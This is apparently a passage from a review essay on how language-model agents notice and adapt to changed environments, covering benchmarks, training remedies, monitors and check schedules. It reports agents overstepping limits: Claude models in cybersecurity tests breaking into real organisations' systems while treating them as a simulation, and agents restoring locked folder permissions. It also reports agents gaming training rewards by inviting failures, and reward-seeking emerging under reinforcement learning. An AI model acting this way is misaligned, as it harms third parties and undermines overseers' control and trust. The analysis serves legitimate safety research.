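This was a common mistake. Across all eight models, the agents identified 33.5% of the changes that altered which numbers mattered but only 10.8% of those that reversed a number's effect. Some of this difference comes from the scoring, which counts a reversal as identified only if the agent had the direction right both before and after the change. In 36.3% of episodes, the agent's final description of the rule was the same as the one it had given just before the change. The rate was 65.6% for GPT-6 Luna and 12.1% for Gemini-3.8-Flash.

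AdaExploreBench provides little evidence about false alarms. In episodes without a change, Wang and colleagues asked agents to describe the rule only once, at the end, so they could not count how many wrongly believed it had changed. As in card sorting, the feedback also has no noise, so agents never see a chance failure that they could mistake for a change.

### A grid world with noise and frequent shifts

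An earlier study, *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, February 2026), did include noise. It had five models collect three key fragments in a grid and leave through a door. The agent sees only the 25 squares around it, and may see some of them incorrectly. Its moves sometimes fail. Conditions in the world change every 25 steps, the agent jumps to another square every 50, and its actions become less reliable or more costly every 100. It can spend energy to see further or to reveal hidden squares.

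GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash won 34% to 50% of games on the smallest grid (6×6) and 26% to 38% on a 10×10 grid. Qwen3-235B won one of its 50 games on the smallest grid and none on the larger grids. Each model played 50 games per grid size, so differences between models of less than about 20 percentage points could be due to chance, and the results don't reliably rank the first four.

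From the agents' actions and from tests of single disturbances, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka identify several ways of failing:

- Some agents commit too early to a guess about how the hidden rules work.
- Some gather too little information, and others spend too much on it.
- Some don't adjust after a shift.

Qwen3 used most of its energy early by trying tiles whose effects it didn't know. The other four models explored at the start and then almost stopped. That is sensible in a fixed world, but it leaves an agent with outdated information if the world changes later.

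However, the success rates mostly reflect difficulties other than the shifts. On the smallest grid, the four better models' successful games lasted 23 to 43 steps on average, so many of them included at most one shift. Few can have reached step 100, when the agent's own actions changed. The shifts were also only partly hidden, because the instructions warned that the world might change and the log of recent events marked each shift "ENV SHIFT".

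The tests of single disturbances used only five games per setting, so one extra win raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when it jumped to another square every ten steps. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that the jumps gave it free exploration, but five games are too few to tell.

### Learning new rules and noticing changed ones

Models score low on these tests, though they have quickly become better at learning unfamiliar games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents turn-based games on a coloured grid that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each game combines several mechanics, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

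The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people who were also new to the game:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% for the level. Later levels count for more, and a run stops after five times the human number of actions. An agent that used all of those actions to finish the first of five levels, and finished no others, would score about 0.3% for the game. The best models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% in March 2026, so they may have finished some early levels slowly, but they made almost no progress beyond them.

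Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*) and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). These scores all come from the standard setup, in which the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. When GPT-6 Astra could also keep its hidden reasoning from one step to the next, it scored 99.9%.

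ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists adaptation among the test's demands, alongside novelty, ambiguity and planning. Here it means adapting to a game the player has never seen. The rules don't change within a game. ARC Prize describes the mechanics and goals as deterministic, and later levels are designed to add to earlier lessons rather than overturn them. A player does have to drop wrong guesses, which takes some of the same skill as diagnosing a change. But an agent could do very well without ever giving up a rule it had confirmed, and the test would not penalise it for treating one failed action as proof that the rules had changed.

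It also makes sense that keeping old reasoning helped so much in a game with fixed rules, where what the agent worked out 50 steps ago is still true. After an unannounced rule change, some of that reasoning would be wrong, and the agent would need to know which parts to discard. It is an open question whether the setup that raised GPT-6 Astra's score to 99.9% would then help or hinder it.

The ability to learn a new game quickly should still help after a change, because an agent that discovers its old rule no longer holds has to learn the new one. This gives some reason to expect better results from the newest models, but none of the three studies of changing environments tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or any Claude model, including Claude Fable 5.2. The most recent models they tested are GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini-3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all in AdaExploreBench. The terminal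 tests used older models, the strongest of which was GPT-5.5 from April 2026.

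## Changes that produce no error

An agent gets an error message when a command fails, but many changes give no such signal. If a museum has closed for renovation, an agent can still include it in a travel plan, and the plan will look as good as it would have a year earlier. The traveller later finds the doors locked, but the agent usually never hears about it. Nothing the agent sees while writing the plan shows that the museum has closed, so it can learn of the change only by checking.

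### The same change, asked about in two ways

Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BLINDTOCHANGE*, tested whether models that can search the web check that what they learned is still true. Their example is the Bayeux Tapestry Museum in Normandy, which is closed until October 2027. When they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro about visiting the museum, it found out about the closure and suggested alternatives. But when they asked the same model for a five-day itinerary in Normandy, it recommended the museum as an afternoon stop.

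The benchmark uses 2,078 deaths and 751 ended terms of office from Wikidata, a public database. All date from February to June 2026, after every training cutoff the models' makers had reported. Each test item pairs a direct question with an indirect one about the same event. For Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist who died on 5 March 2026, the direct question is whether he is alive. The indirect question is which veteran British computer scientists who have criticised early flaws in programming languages could write a new foreword for a book. A model fails the indirect question if it recommends Hoare.

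A model might leave Hoare out simply because his name didn't come up. The researchers therefore asked each model every indirect question three times with search switched off, and kept a question for that model only if all three answers recommended the person. A model that didn't search would thus be expected to get almost every remaining question wrong. The researchers then tested each model on up to 200 questions of each kind.

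Eight models were tested at low and high reasoning effort, though for seven of them "low" meant that reasoning was off. Six ran with their maker's own search system, and all eight ran with a shared search tool. In the shared setup, each model received the current date, a training cutoff date, and an instruction to search if a fact might have changed since the cutoff. The table shows the median drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from direct to indirect questions.

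| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, maker's own search | 40.5 | 27.5 |
| Deaths, shared search | 42.5 | 21.8 |
| Ended terms of office, maker's own search | 18.7 | 15.0 |
| Ended terms of office, shared search | 13.0 | 8.2 |

The information was easy to find. At high effort, every model except MiMo-V2.5-Pro answered at least 96% of the direct questions about deaths correctly in both setups. The drops varied widely between models, which the medians don't show. When the models used their own search at high effort, GPT-5.4 dropped by 8 points on deaths and MiMo-V2.5-Pro by 51.5.

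These figures don't estimate how often ordinary answers are out of date, because the filter keeps questions that a model gets wrong without searching. The scoring may also slightly overstate success, since a model that searches can pass by coming across other names and dropping Hoare from its list without learning that he has died.

### Most failures came from not looking

GPT-5.4 is the clearest example. Phukan and colleagues gave it and four other models the same search tool and the same 200 indirect questions about deaths. At low effort, GPT-5.4 made no search on 58.5% of the questions and got 26% right. At high effort, it searched on 97.5% of them, with a median of 16 queries, and got 90.5% right.

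More reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making the models search more often, and little by improving their use of what they found. Across the seven models that completed both effort levels with shared search, higher effort reduced failures in which the model made no relevant search by 28.9 points on average and raised accuracy by 28.1 points. Claude Opus 4.7 made no search on 68% of the death questions at low effort and 23% at high effort, but when it made at least two searches, its accuracy was almost the same at both levels (79% and 78%).

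Models were more likely to check whether someone still held an office than whether someone was still alive. For deaths, at least 75% of failures involved no relevant search in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort. For ended terms, a median of half the failures involved no search directly about the change.

A search can't reveal a change if all its results predate the change. DeepSeek-V4-Pro recommended Ed Iskenderian, an American hot-rod builder who had died in February 2026. It had searched for his name with the words "alive 2025", and the results, all from before his death, described his 103rd and 104th birthdays. The model still told the user that it had verified people's current status. GLM-5.1, by contrast, recommended the American football player Craig Morton even though one of its searches had returned a report of his death.

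### Which facts merit a check

Phukan and colleagues expect that telling the agent to verify everything its answer depends on would help, but they didn't test this, and they point out that it scales badly. An answer that recommends a speaker depends on unstated assumptions, such as that the speaker is alive. The agent has to list these assumptions before it can check them, and whenever a speaker fails a check, it has to check a replacement too.

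Suppose an agent needs five conference speakers, each of whom must meet three conditions, and each condition has an independent 10% chance of no longer holding. A candidate meets all three 73% of the time, so the agent has to consider about seven people. If it drops each unsuitable candidate at the first failed check, it makes about 19 checks in total. If it checked nothing, the list would contain at least one unsuitable speaker 79% of the time. Nineteen checks are reasonable for this task, but an agent that makes hundreds of small decisions in a job could not put the same effort into each one.

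It can be more selective by comparing the cost of a check with the harm it could prevent. If a check is reliable and the agent will act on the result, it is worth making when

probability that the fact has changed × harm of relying on it > cost of the check

The earlier threshold for abandoning a pattern uses the same kind of comparison. If a wrong answer is 200 times as bad as having to search, the agent should search whenever the chance of a change exceeds 0.5%. That chance grows the longer the agent goes without evidence, as it does for an option the agent has stopped trying.

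A rule such as "check facts that change often" doesn't account for the harm an outdated fact can do. Phukan and colleagues note that a death is rare but rules out every recommendation that depends on the person being alive. An average rate can also be badly wrong for a particular case. Iskenderian was 104, an age at which people have a high chance of dying within a year. Requests for "veteran" artists or scientists select older people, so an agent answering them should be quicker to check whether someone is alive than it would be for the general population.

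Selective checking still depends on the agent thinking of the right assumption to check. Phukan and colleagues imagine a user who asks where to go on safari next month. A drought has driven the animals away from a popular reserve, but the reserve is still open, so an agent that checks only whether it is open will recommend it. Predicting poor sightings from a known drought is much easier than listing everything that could spoil a safari. Phukan and colleagues therefore suggest combining checks with regular updates to the model's own knowledge, which could also give it hints about what to check.

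### Useful information that agents pass over

An agent that explores its environment may still ignore something important it finds. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested this by putting the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to find it. They used three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks; SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues to fix; and AppWorld, a set of everyday jobs such as managing email. In the first two, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, it was available through a command that was listed and described in the help text.

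| | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The ranges cover three models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning with extra training. A more explicit file name made no difference. On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b opened a file called "SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md" in only 7% of runs.

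To check whether the agents suspected a trap, Engländer and colleagues had a model review what gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 wrote in the three turns after each sighting. It found no case in which an agent rejected the solution as suspicious, and at most 5% in which the agent stated a preference for its own approach. Usually the agent didn't mention the solution, or mentioned it and moved on. The agents were able to use it, however. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b passed 82% of tasks when it was instructed to run the file, compared with 56% when the file was merely there. Prompting it to reflect when the file appeared raised the share of runs in which it used the file from 37% to 53%.

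Ignoring an answer key differs from missing a rule change because the agent's usual method still works. It may even be a sensible habit, since most files in a folder are irrelevant and copying an answer could be cheating. The judge could count only the reasons that agents wrote down, so it may have missed some deliberate refusals. Still, the result suggests that having evidence in the context does not ensure that an agent responds to it. Even Grok-4.20 usually recognised a problem in the altered terminal tasks, where the change got in its way. However, it was not one of the three models tested here, so the comparison is only suggestive.

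Engländer and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible. In the examples models learn from, the results of each action usually fit the expert's plan, so a model learns to look for what it expected to find. The researchers tried three kinds of training to counter this, including one in which files disappeared and came back during a task, but none made agents more likely to use the solution.

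*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* makes a broader criticism.

This 2026 position paper argues, without an experiment, that current language model agents vary their behaviour at random instead of building a model of their surroundings and improving it as they act. Consistent with this, Engländer and colleagues found that making gpt-oss-120b's output more random had a negligible effect on how often it used the solution.

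### Real systems mistaken for part of a test

A much more serious case came to light in July 2026. Anthropic had been running cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave the models access to it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found three incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth.

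The instructions in these runs were wrong from the start, so no rule changed along the way. But the models were in the same position as an agent after a silent change, because real systems responded much as a good simulation would have and no error message contradicted the instructions.

The models in the first three incidents went wrong in different ways. Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that the internet might be real, which would make its plan unacceptable. It talked itself out of the idea partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model ran tests, wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the internet, and stopped only when it recognised a real company.

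Anthropic at first explained this as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had arguably reasonable grounds for their false belief. This explanation has some merit, since designers make such simulations realistic on purpose, so a realistic detail is only weak evidence of a real system. But many weak signs can add up to strong evidence. If the instructions made a model 99% sure that it was in a simulation, and each new sign was twice as probable on the real internet as in a simulation, seven independent signs would make the real internet the more likely explanation.

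In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revised the explanation and attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. The investigators had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from its run in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly reasoned this way for only 1% of its actions. Some of that difference is legitimate, because the copies didn't see the earlier context, in which the instructions ruled out internet access.

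Replays with edited evidence are more informative. Anthropic went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its harmful plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. Failure to notice the signs therefore can't explain why it continued. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

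Opus 4.7's mistake was about permission. It acted against the target in 69% of replays, and further evidence that the company was real barely changed that rate, to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and most of those remaining actions were harmless reading. A direct prohibition lowered it to zero.

Pressure to finish the task probably contributed as well. The research model's intended target had shut down partway through the run. When Anthropic replayed that moment and let the model end the task without penalty, it did so every time. The model's earlier turns also seem to have played a part. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of which systems were in scope came last in the context, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. This resembles agents' tendency to copy their own earlier actions.

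Training may also have encouraged the mistaken inference. Many of the environments Claude models train in are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right during training. Anthropic considers this a possible source of bias but did not find a single root cause.

The incidents are a warning to anyone who judges such runs not to take an agent's stated reasoning as a record of what it believed. Anthropic acknowledges that it made this mistake in its July report. One of its automated monitors made a similar mistake, flagging about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

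In a simulated recreation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. The recreation therefore can't show how they would act if they reached real systems again. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), which covers a separate incident during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested.

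## Making agents better at leaving a failed pattern

Agents get stuck at different points after a change, and a remedy for one point may do nothing for another. In the altered terminal tasks, most agents noticed that something was wrong, but the weaker ones often failed to act on it. Singh and colleagues found that after diagnosing the change, GPT-5.5 switched to a working method at the next step 71% of the time, and Mistral-Large-3 only 27%. An agent that has put a closed museum in an itinerary has a different problem, because it sees no sign of the change until something prompts it to check. Builders will usually start by changing the agent's instructions, because that is easy to try and undo.

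### Labelling each action

Singh and colleagues had an agent label the purpose of each command before choosing the command itself. The labels were *execute* (carrying out a method the agent already has), *inspect* (gathering information), *diagnose* (looking for the cause of a failure or surprise), *revise* (starting on a different method) and *verify* (checking a result). To repeat a failed command, the agent would first have to decide that executing was still the right thing to do.

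They tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model they had already trained on changed tasks. Adding the labels to its instructions raised its success on new changed tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%, with 1,120 runs for each figure. If the runs were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be just under 4 points, so chance could explain the 3.1-point gain. That is less likely because both sets of runs used the same 140 tasks. Another copy of the model, which used the labels throughout its training, reached 37.9%, a much clearer improvement. Success on unchanged tasks also rose, from 59.8% to 61.3% with the labels only in the instructions and to 64.3% with the labels used in training, so if the labels made the agent drop methods that still worked, it didn't do so often enough to lower its score.

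The new instructions also contained advice, such as to keep going while an approach is making progress and to diagnose or revise when an assumption appears false. No version gave the advice without the labels, so it's impossible to tell which helped. A builder can use both, since they add only a few words to each command. It's less clear how much they would help a large current model, which may already reason this way unprompted. A label also doesn't guarantee the behaviour it names, since an agent can write "revise" in front of a command that keeps the mistaken assumption.

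### Training on changed tasks

A builder who can retrain the model has a stronger option. Singh and colleagues split 8,000 terminal tasks in half and used AGNI, their automated method for breaking an assumption, to make a changed version of every task in the first half. They then built three training sets of 8,000 tasks each. One had only original tasks. The *unpaired* set combined the changed versions from the first half with the originals from the second, so each task appeared in only one form. The *paired* set had both the original and the changed version of every task in the first half.

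Most of the training used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each task several times (16 here) and is updated to favour the attempts that scored above the group's average. The table shows Qwen3-8B's success on test tasks that were not in any training set.

| Training | Unchanged tasks | Changed tasks | Gap in points | Changed as a share of unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
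| None beyond the released model | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| GRPO, original tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| ECHO, original tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| GRPO, unpaired | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| GRPO, paired | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |
| GRPO, paired, with labels | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 59% |

Ordinary GRPO training widened the gap by more than 16 points. As the last column shows, though, the model succeeded about a fifth as often on changed tasks as on unchanged ones both before and after training. Training made the model more capable but no better at coping with a change, as one would expect if none of the training tasks rewarded adapting.

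ECHO trains the model to predict the terminal's output as well as to solve the task. More surprisingly, it more than doubled success on changed tasks relative to GRPO without training on any changed tasks. This may be because a model that has learned what normally follows a command can more easily recognise an abnormal result, or the model may just be more capable. Singh and colleagues used only GRPO for the changed-task training, so nobody knows whether the gains from ECHO and from changed-task training would add up.

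Paired data had a measured advantage of only about 2 points, too small to rely on. In theory, it should teach the lesson better. A model can do well by learning which method goes with which task if each task appears in only one form, but when a task appears in both forms, no fixed method works for both and the model has to use the results to tell which version it has. Training ran for at most 500 updates of 16 tasks each, enough to go through the 8,000 tasks once, so the model had little chance to memorise a method for each task anyway. Paired data also halves the number of different tasks.

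Paired training also helped a larger model, raising Qwen3-14B from 24.6% to 35.5% on changed tasks and from 65.3% to 67.1% on unchanged ones. On the harder TB-Lite tasks, however, the smaller model improved only from 2.7% to 5.0% and the larger from 2.9% to 5.5%. AGNI also produced the changes in both test sets, so part of the gain may come from learning the kinds of changes AGNI tends to make.

This remedy requires access to the model's parameters, thousands of automatically graded tasks, and a way to confirm that each changed task is still solvable. At 16 attempts per task, one pass through the training set takes 128,000 runs.

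### Why rewarding the steps helped so little

Singh and colleagues tried directly rewarding the steps associated with good adaptation, which are diagnosing, revising and verifying. They tested three schemes, each adding small bonuses to the 1 point for completing a task. On changed tasks, the schemes reached 38.0%, 25.1% and 38.8%, compared with 37.9% for training with labels alone.

The scheme that did harm, called Diagnosed Exploration, shows how such a reward can go wrong. After a command had failed and the agent had issued one labelled "diagnose" or "revise", it earned 0.1 for each new attempt at a fix, up to two. Any failed command in the run cost 0.05. The designers made sure that an agent couldn't profit from causing failures in a run that it ended up failing, because bonuses there were worth only a quarter as much:

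failed run: 0.25 × (0.1 + 0.1) − 0.05 = 0

A successful run paid the bonuses in full:

successful run with a failure and two fixes: 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.05 = 1.15

An agent that did everything right the first time earned a reward of 1. GRPO compares attempts at the same task with each other, so if all 16 succeeded, the bonus was the main remaining difference between their rewards, and it favoured the attempts in which something had gone wrong. This probably helps explain why the share of commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%. The agent followed 88.2% of failures with a diagnosis or revision within two commands, up from 31.5%, but it solved fewer tasks, both changed and unchanged.

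Another scheme rewarded the agent for checking the result after the last change to the environment. The agent then did so in 87.3% of runs, up from 49.4%, but it declared itself finished, which earned no reward, in only 0.3% of runs. Its success rate held up because the tests checked only the state of the machine. In real use, an agent that never reports that it has finished would be a nuisance.

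The best-scoring scheme added bonuses for checking and for finishing, but only when the task succeeded. It beat plain training with labels by 0.9 points, which is well within the noise. All three schemes rewarded labels and patterns of commands, which a program can count, but none measured whether a diagnosis was correct. Success on changed tasks already measures this indirectly, because an agent can't solve them without a correct diagnosis.

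### A separate monitor

When retraining isn't possible, a builder can run a monitor alongside the agent. Before each action, the agent or a second program writes down the expected result in a form a computer can check, such as a page title, a number of rows or a confirmation code. The monitor compares the expected result with the actual one and adds up the mismatches, for example with the CUSUM running total described earlier.

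The builder should set the monitor's alarm threshold according to how many false alarms whoever responds to them can tolerate. To do this, the builder can run the monitor on records from a period when everything worked and raise the threshold until alarms are rare enough. If the monitor raises no alarm in n steps, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 steps without an alarm. To measure how many changes the monitor misses, the builder has to break something on purpose, because records of normal work contain no changes to detect.

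A monitor can use the agent's own confidence as one input, but the raw number is misleading. Plaut describes a study that tested 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions and measured confidence as the probability a model gave its chosen answer. In models tuned for chat, this probability didn't match how often they were right. But it tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. Plaut gives the example of a model that's always 90% confident when right and 80% confident when wrong. An alarm that goes off below 85% confidence would catch every error, but one set at 50% would never go off. The threshold therefore has to come from past results. Multiple-choice questions are also much simpler than an agent's work, so confidence may be a weaker signal for agents.

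A monitor can't detect a change if every result it checks still comes out as expected. Singh and colleagues built such a case with Git, which tracks versions of files. The agent had to recover lost edits to a website, including a biography that mentioned Stanford. Normally Git would have stopped at the conflicting versions and let the agent choose. In the altered environment, Git reused an old decision to keep the earlier biography and marked the file as ready to save. In two runs, Kimi-2.6 saw a notice about this and read the old text. In one, it compared the file with the user's request, noticed that the Stanford update was missing and restored it. In the other, it relied on Git's status and reported that the edits were back. A monitor that checked whether the conflict was resolved would have passed both runs.

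When the monitor raises an alarm, it should also report the expected result, the observed result and when the two last matched. An agent that has already noticed the problem can use these details to diagnose the cause.

### Checking again on a schedule

A change that raises no alarm will come to light only if someone checks. How often to check depends on three estimates. Let c be the cost of a check, h the hazard rate per step, and M the harm from each step taken after an unnoticed change. With a check every n steps, a change goes unnoticed for about n/2 steps on average, so

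average cost per step ≈ c/n + hMn/2

The best interval is the one that makes the two terms equal:

n = √(2c / hM)

This assumes that a check always reveals a change and that changes are rare compared with checks. The estimates needn't be precise. Because the interval depends on the square root of the hazard rate, a fourfold error in that rate changes the interval only twofold, and checking half or twice as often as is ideal raises the average total loss by 25%.

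Choosing what to check is harder. Checking a single assumption, such as whether a folder is still writable, can catch a change before it does any damage, but only if someone thought to check it. Comparing the finished work with what the user wanted happens later, but it can catch more problems, including ones whose causes nobody anticipated. The agent in the successful Git run made this comparison, and it only needed to know that the biography should mention Stanford, without suspecting Git in advance.

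The schedule can also include methods that the agent has abandoned, in case a false alarm was the reason.

### Stopping, asking for help or falling back

Plaut argues that an agent that suspects a change should ask for help and behave cautiously until help arrives, because its training can't resolve some ambiguous situations. He imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on a clear counter and now finds a vase there. Nothing in its training indicates whether breaking the vase would matter. Constant supervision would also deal with this, but it takes far more people than answering an agent's requests.

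The simplest approach is to let the agent quit. Plaut describes an experiment in which Bonagiri and colleagues gave 12 language models 144 tasks that involved using tools. Another model scored each run from 0 to 3 on safety and on helpfulness. Telling the agents they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. More specific instructions required the agent to quit if it couldn't rule out harm from any of its possible next actions, or if it needed more information about the task or the situation to act safely. These raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The proprietary models among the 12 gained 0.64 on safety, though some lost more helpfulness.

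That is a large benefit from a paragraph of text. But the experiment had no condition that urged the agents to be careful without offering a way out, so the warning may have caused much of the benefit. The tasks also weren't designed around rule changes. The results show that agents can recognise many risky situations when told to look for them, but that helps little if a changed situation looks ordinary.

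The theoretical results that Plaut reports have the same limit. In one, an agent works in an unfamiliar environment where a single mistake can be irreparable. When its situation differs too much from those it has met before, it asks a mentor to show it the right action. Plaut and colleagues proved that the agent's shortfall compared with the mentor and its number of requests both grow more slowly than the number of steps. If requests grew with the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask 100 times in 10,000 steps but only 1,000 times in a million. The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are and that what it learned in one carries over to similar ones. A rule change in a familiar situation breaks the second assumption because the right action is now different. The agent would not ask for help, since the situation is the same as before.

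Another result, by Liaw and Plaut, covers an agent without a mentor. At each step, the agent either acts or falls back on a safe option that earns nothing. An agent that always fell back would never improve, so this one acts in situations close to its training and ventures outwards gradually. This approach assumes that results don't suddenly get much worse when the situation changes slightly. Here too, a rule change can break that assumption.

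Falling back usually has drawbacks. An agent that stops halfway through moving files may leave things worse than if it had finished or never begun. Answering agents' requests for help also takes people's time. If 200 agents each ask once a day and each answer takes ten minutes, that is 33 hours of work a day, or about four full-time people.

### Side effects

Any remedy that makes an agent quicker to suspect a change can also cause false alarms. Half the tasks in the paired and unpaired training sets contained a change, a far higher rate than in most real work, so the model may have learned to expect one too readily. Its success on unchanged tasks didn't drop noticeably, but it could still have wasted effort looking for problems that weren't there. AGNI's changes also last for the whole run, so waiting and trying again never helps. A builder could add some tasks with a temporary failure and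 some with nothing wrong, to teach the model to tell these cases apart from lasting changes.

Adapting also takes time. Singh and colleagues found that the models that coped best with changes used 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on changed tasks than on the originals, while the weakest used less than one extra turn. A strict turn limit could therefore cut off agents that are adapting.

Teaching an agent to get past obstacles also carries a safety risk. When a folder has become read-only, Singh and colleagues count restoring write access as a valid adaptation. That's reasonable on a test machine, but at a company, someone may have locked the folder for good reason. They suggest that similar environments could test whether agents respect access boundaries. Until such tests exist for a given agent, it's safer for the agent to ask whenever permissions change.

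More varied training could also affect what the model is trying to do. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, uses a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One of these is *reward-seeking*, in which a model thinks about what will earn it a high score and acts on that.

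An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, helps explain the reasoning. In each environment, an agent can succeed through a skill specific to that environment or by reasoning about the reward. Both improve with practice, and whichever earns more reward becomes more common. If training consists of 128,000 runs, a specific skill gets up to 12,800 runs of practice with ten environments, but only 16 with 8,000 environments. A general strategy like reward-seeking can be practiced in all 128,000 runs either way. If reward-seeking starts with some advantage and carries over between environments at least as well as specific skills do, enough variety will make it dominate, even if it was rare at the start. The toy model makes strong assumptions, such as that getting better at a specific skill doesn't help a reward-seeking agent at all, and its author warns against taking the details too seriously.

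The same post notes that the argument applies to any way of thinking that helps in enough environments. Checking whether a method still works is one such way of thinking, so the pressure that could produce a reward-seeker could also produce the habit that a builder wants from varied training. Whether reward-seeking or checking grows faster probably depends partly on the grading. If an agent can satisfy the grader without doing the task, thinking about the grader gives it an extra advantage.

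Evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run and taught each one that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers another. Later versions more often chose the behavior the grader favored. When vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the effect didn't appear. Neither experiment varied how diverse the training was, so they don't show whether adding changed environments makes reward-seeking more likely. A builder who adds such environments could run this kind of test before and after.

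### Choosing remedies for an agent that files invoices

Suppose an agent files 400 invoices a day through a customer's web form. It runs on a commercial model that the builder can't retrain, which rules out training on changed tasks. Some changes to the form, such as a new required field, will make submissions fail. Submissions will still go through after other changes, such as switching the "amount" box from the total including tax to the amount before tax.

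It makes more sense for the builder to add the action labels now than to wait for proof that they help. The labels are easy to add, while confirming a gain as small as the 3 points that instructions gave Qwen3-8B would take roughly 3,500 test runs with the labels and another 3,500 without.

For failed submissions, a monitor is enough. If 2% normally fail and 60% would fail after a typical change, CUSUM adds 3.4 to the running total for each failure and subtracts 0.9 for each success. With the threshold at 8, three failures among five consecutive invoices set off the alarm. A false alarm would occur by chance about once every 20,000 invoices, or 50 working days, and a real change would take about five invoices to detect. A short website outage would also trigger the alarm, so the agent should stop, wait half an hour and submit one invoice before it concludes that the form has changed.

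The monitor can't detect the new meaning of the amount box, because the form accepts the number. The agent has to open a filed invoice and compare the total payable with the total on the original. Comparing the amount box with what the agent typed isn't enough, because if the agent enters 1,200 as before, the box will show 1,200, but the customer's system will add 20% tax and arrive at 1,440. If a check costs $0.50, a misfiled invoice costs $20 to correct and such a change happens once in 10,000 invoices, the formula gives one check every 22 invoices. That is 18 checks a day, which cost $9, and misfiled invoices cost another $9 a day on average. Checking every invoice would cost $200 a day.

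If a check fails, or the test submission after an alarm fails, the agent should leave the remaining invoices in the queue and contact a person. Invoices are usually due in weeks, so a few hours' delay does little harm. The message should include the last invoice that went through correctly and the first sign of trouble. After a failed check, it should also list everything filed since the last check that passed, at most 22 invoices, so that someone can correct them. The agent can propose a new way to fill in the form, but a person should approve it and review the first few results, because an agent that has misunderstood the new tax rule would misfile every later invoice without getting an error message.
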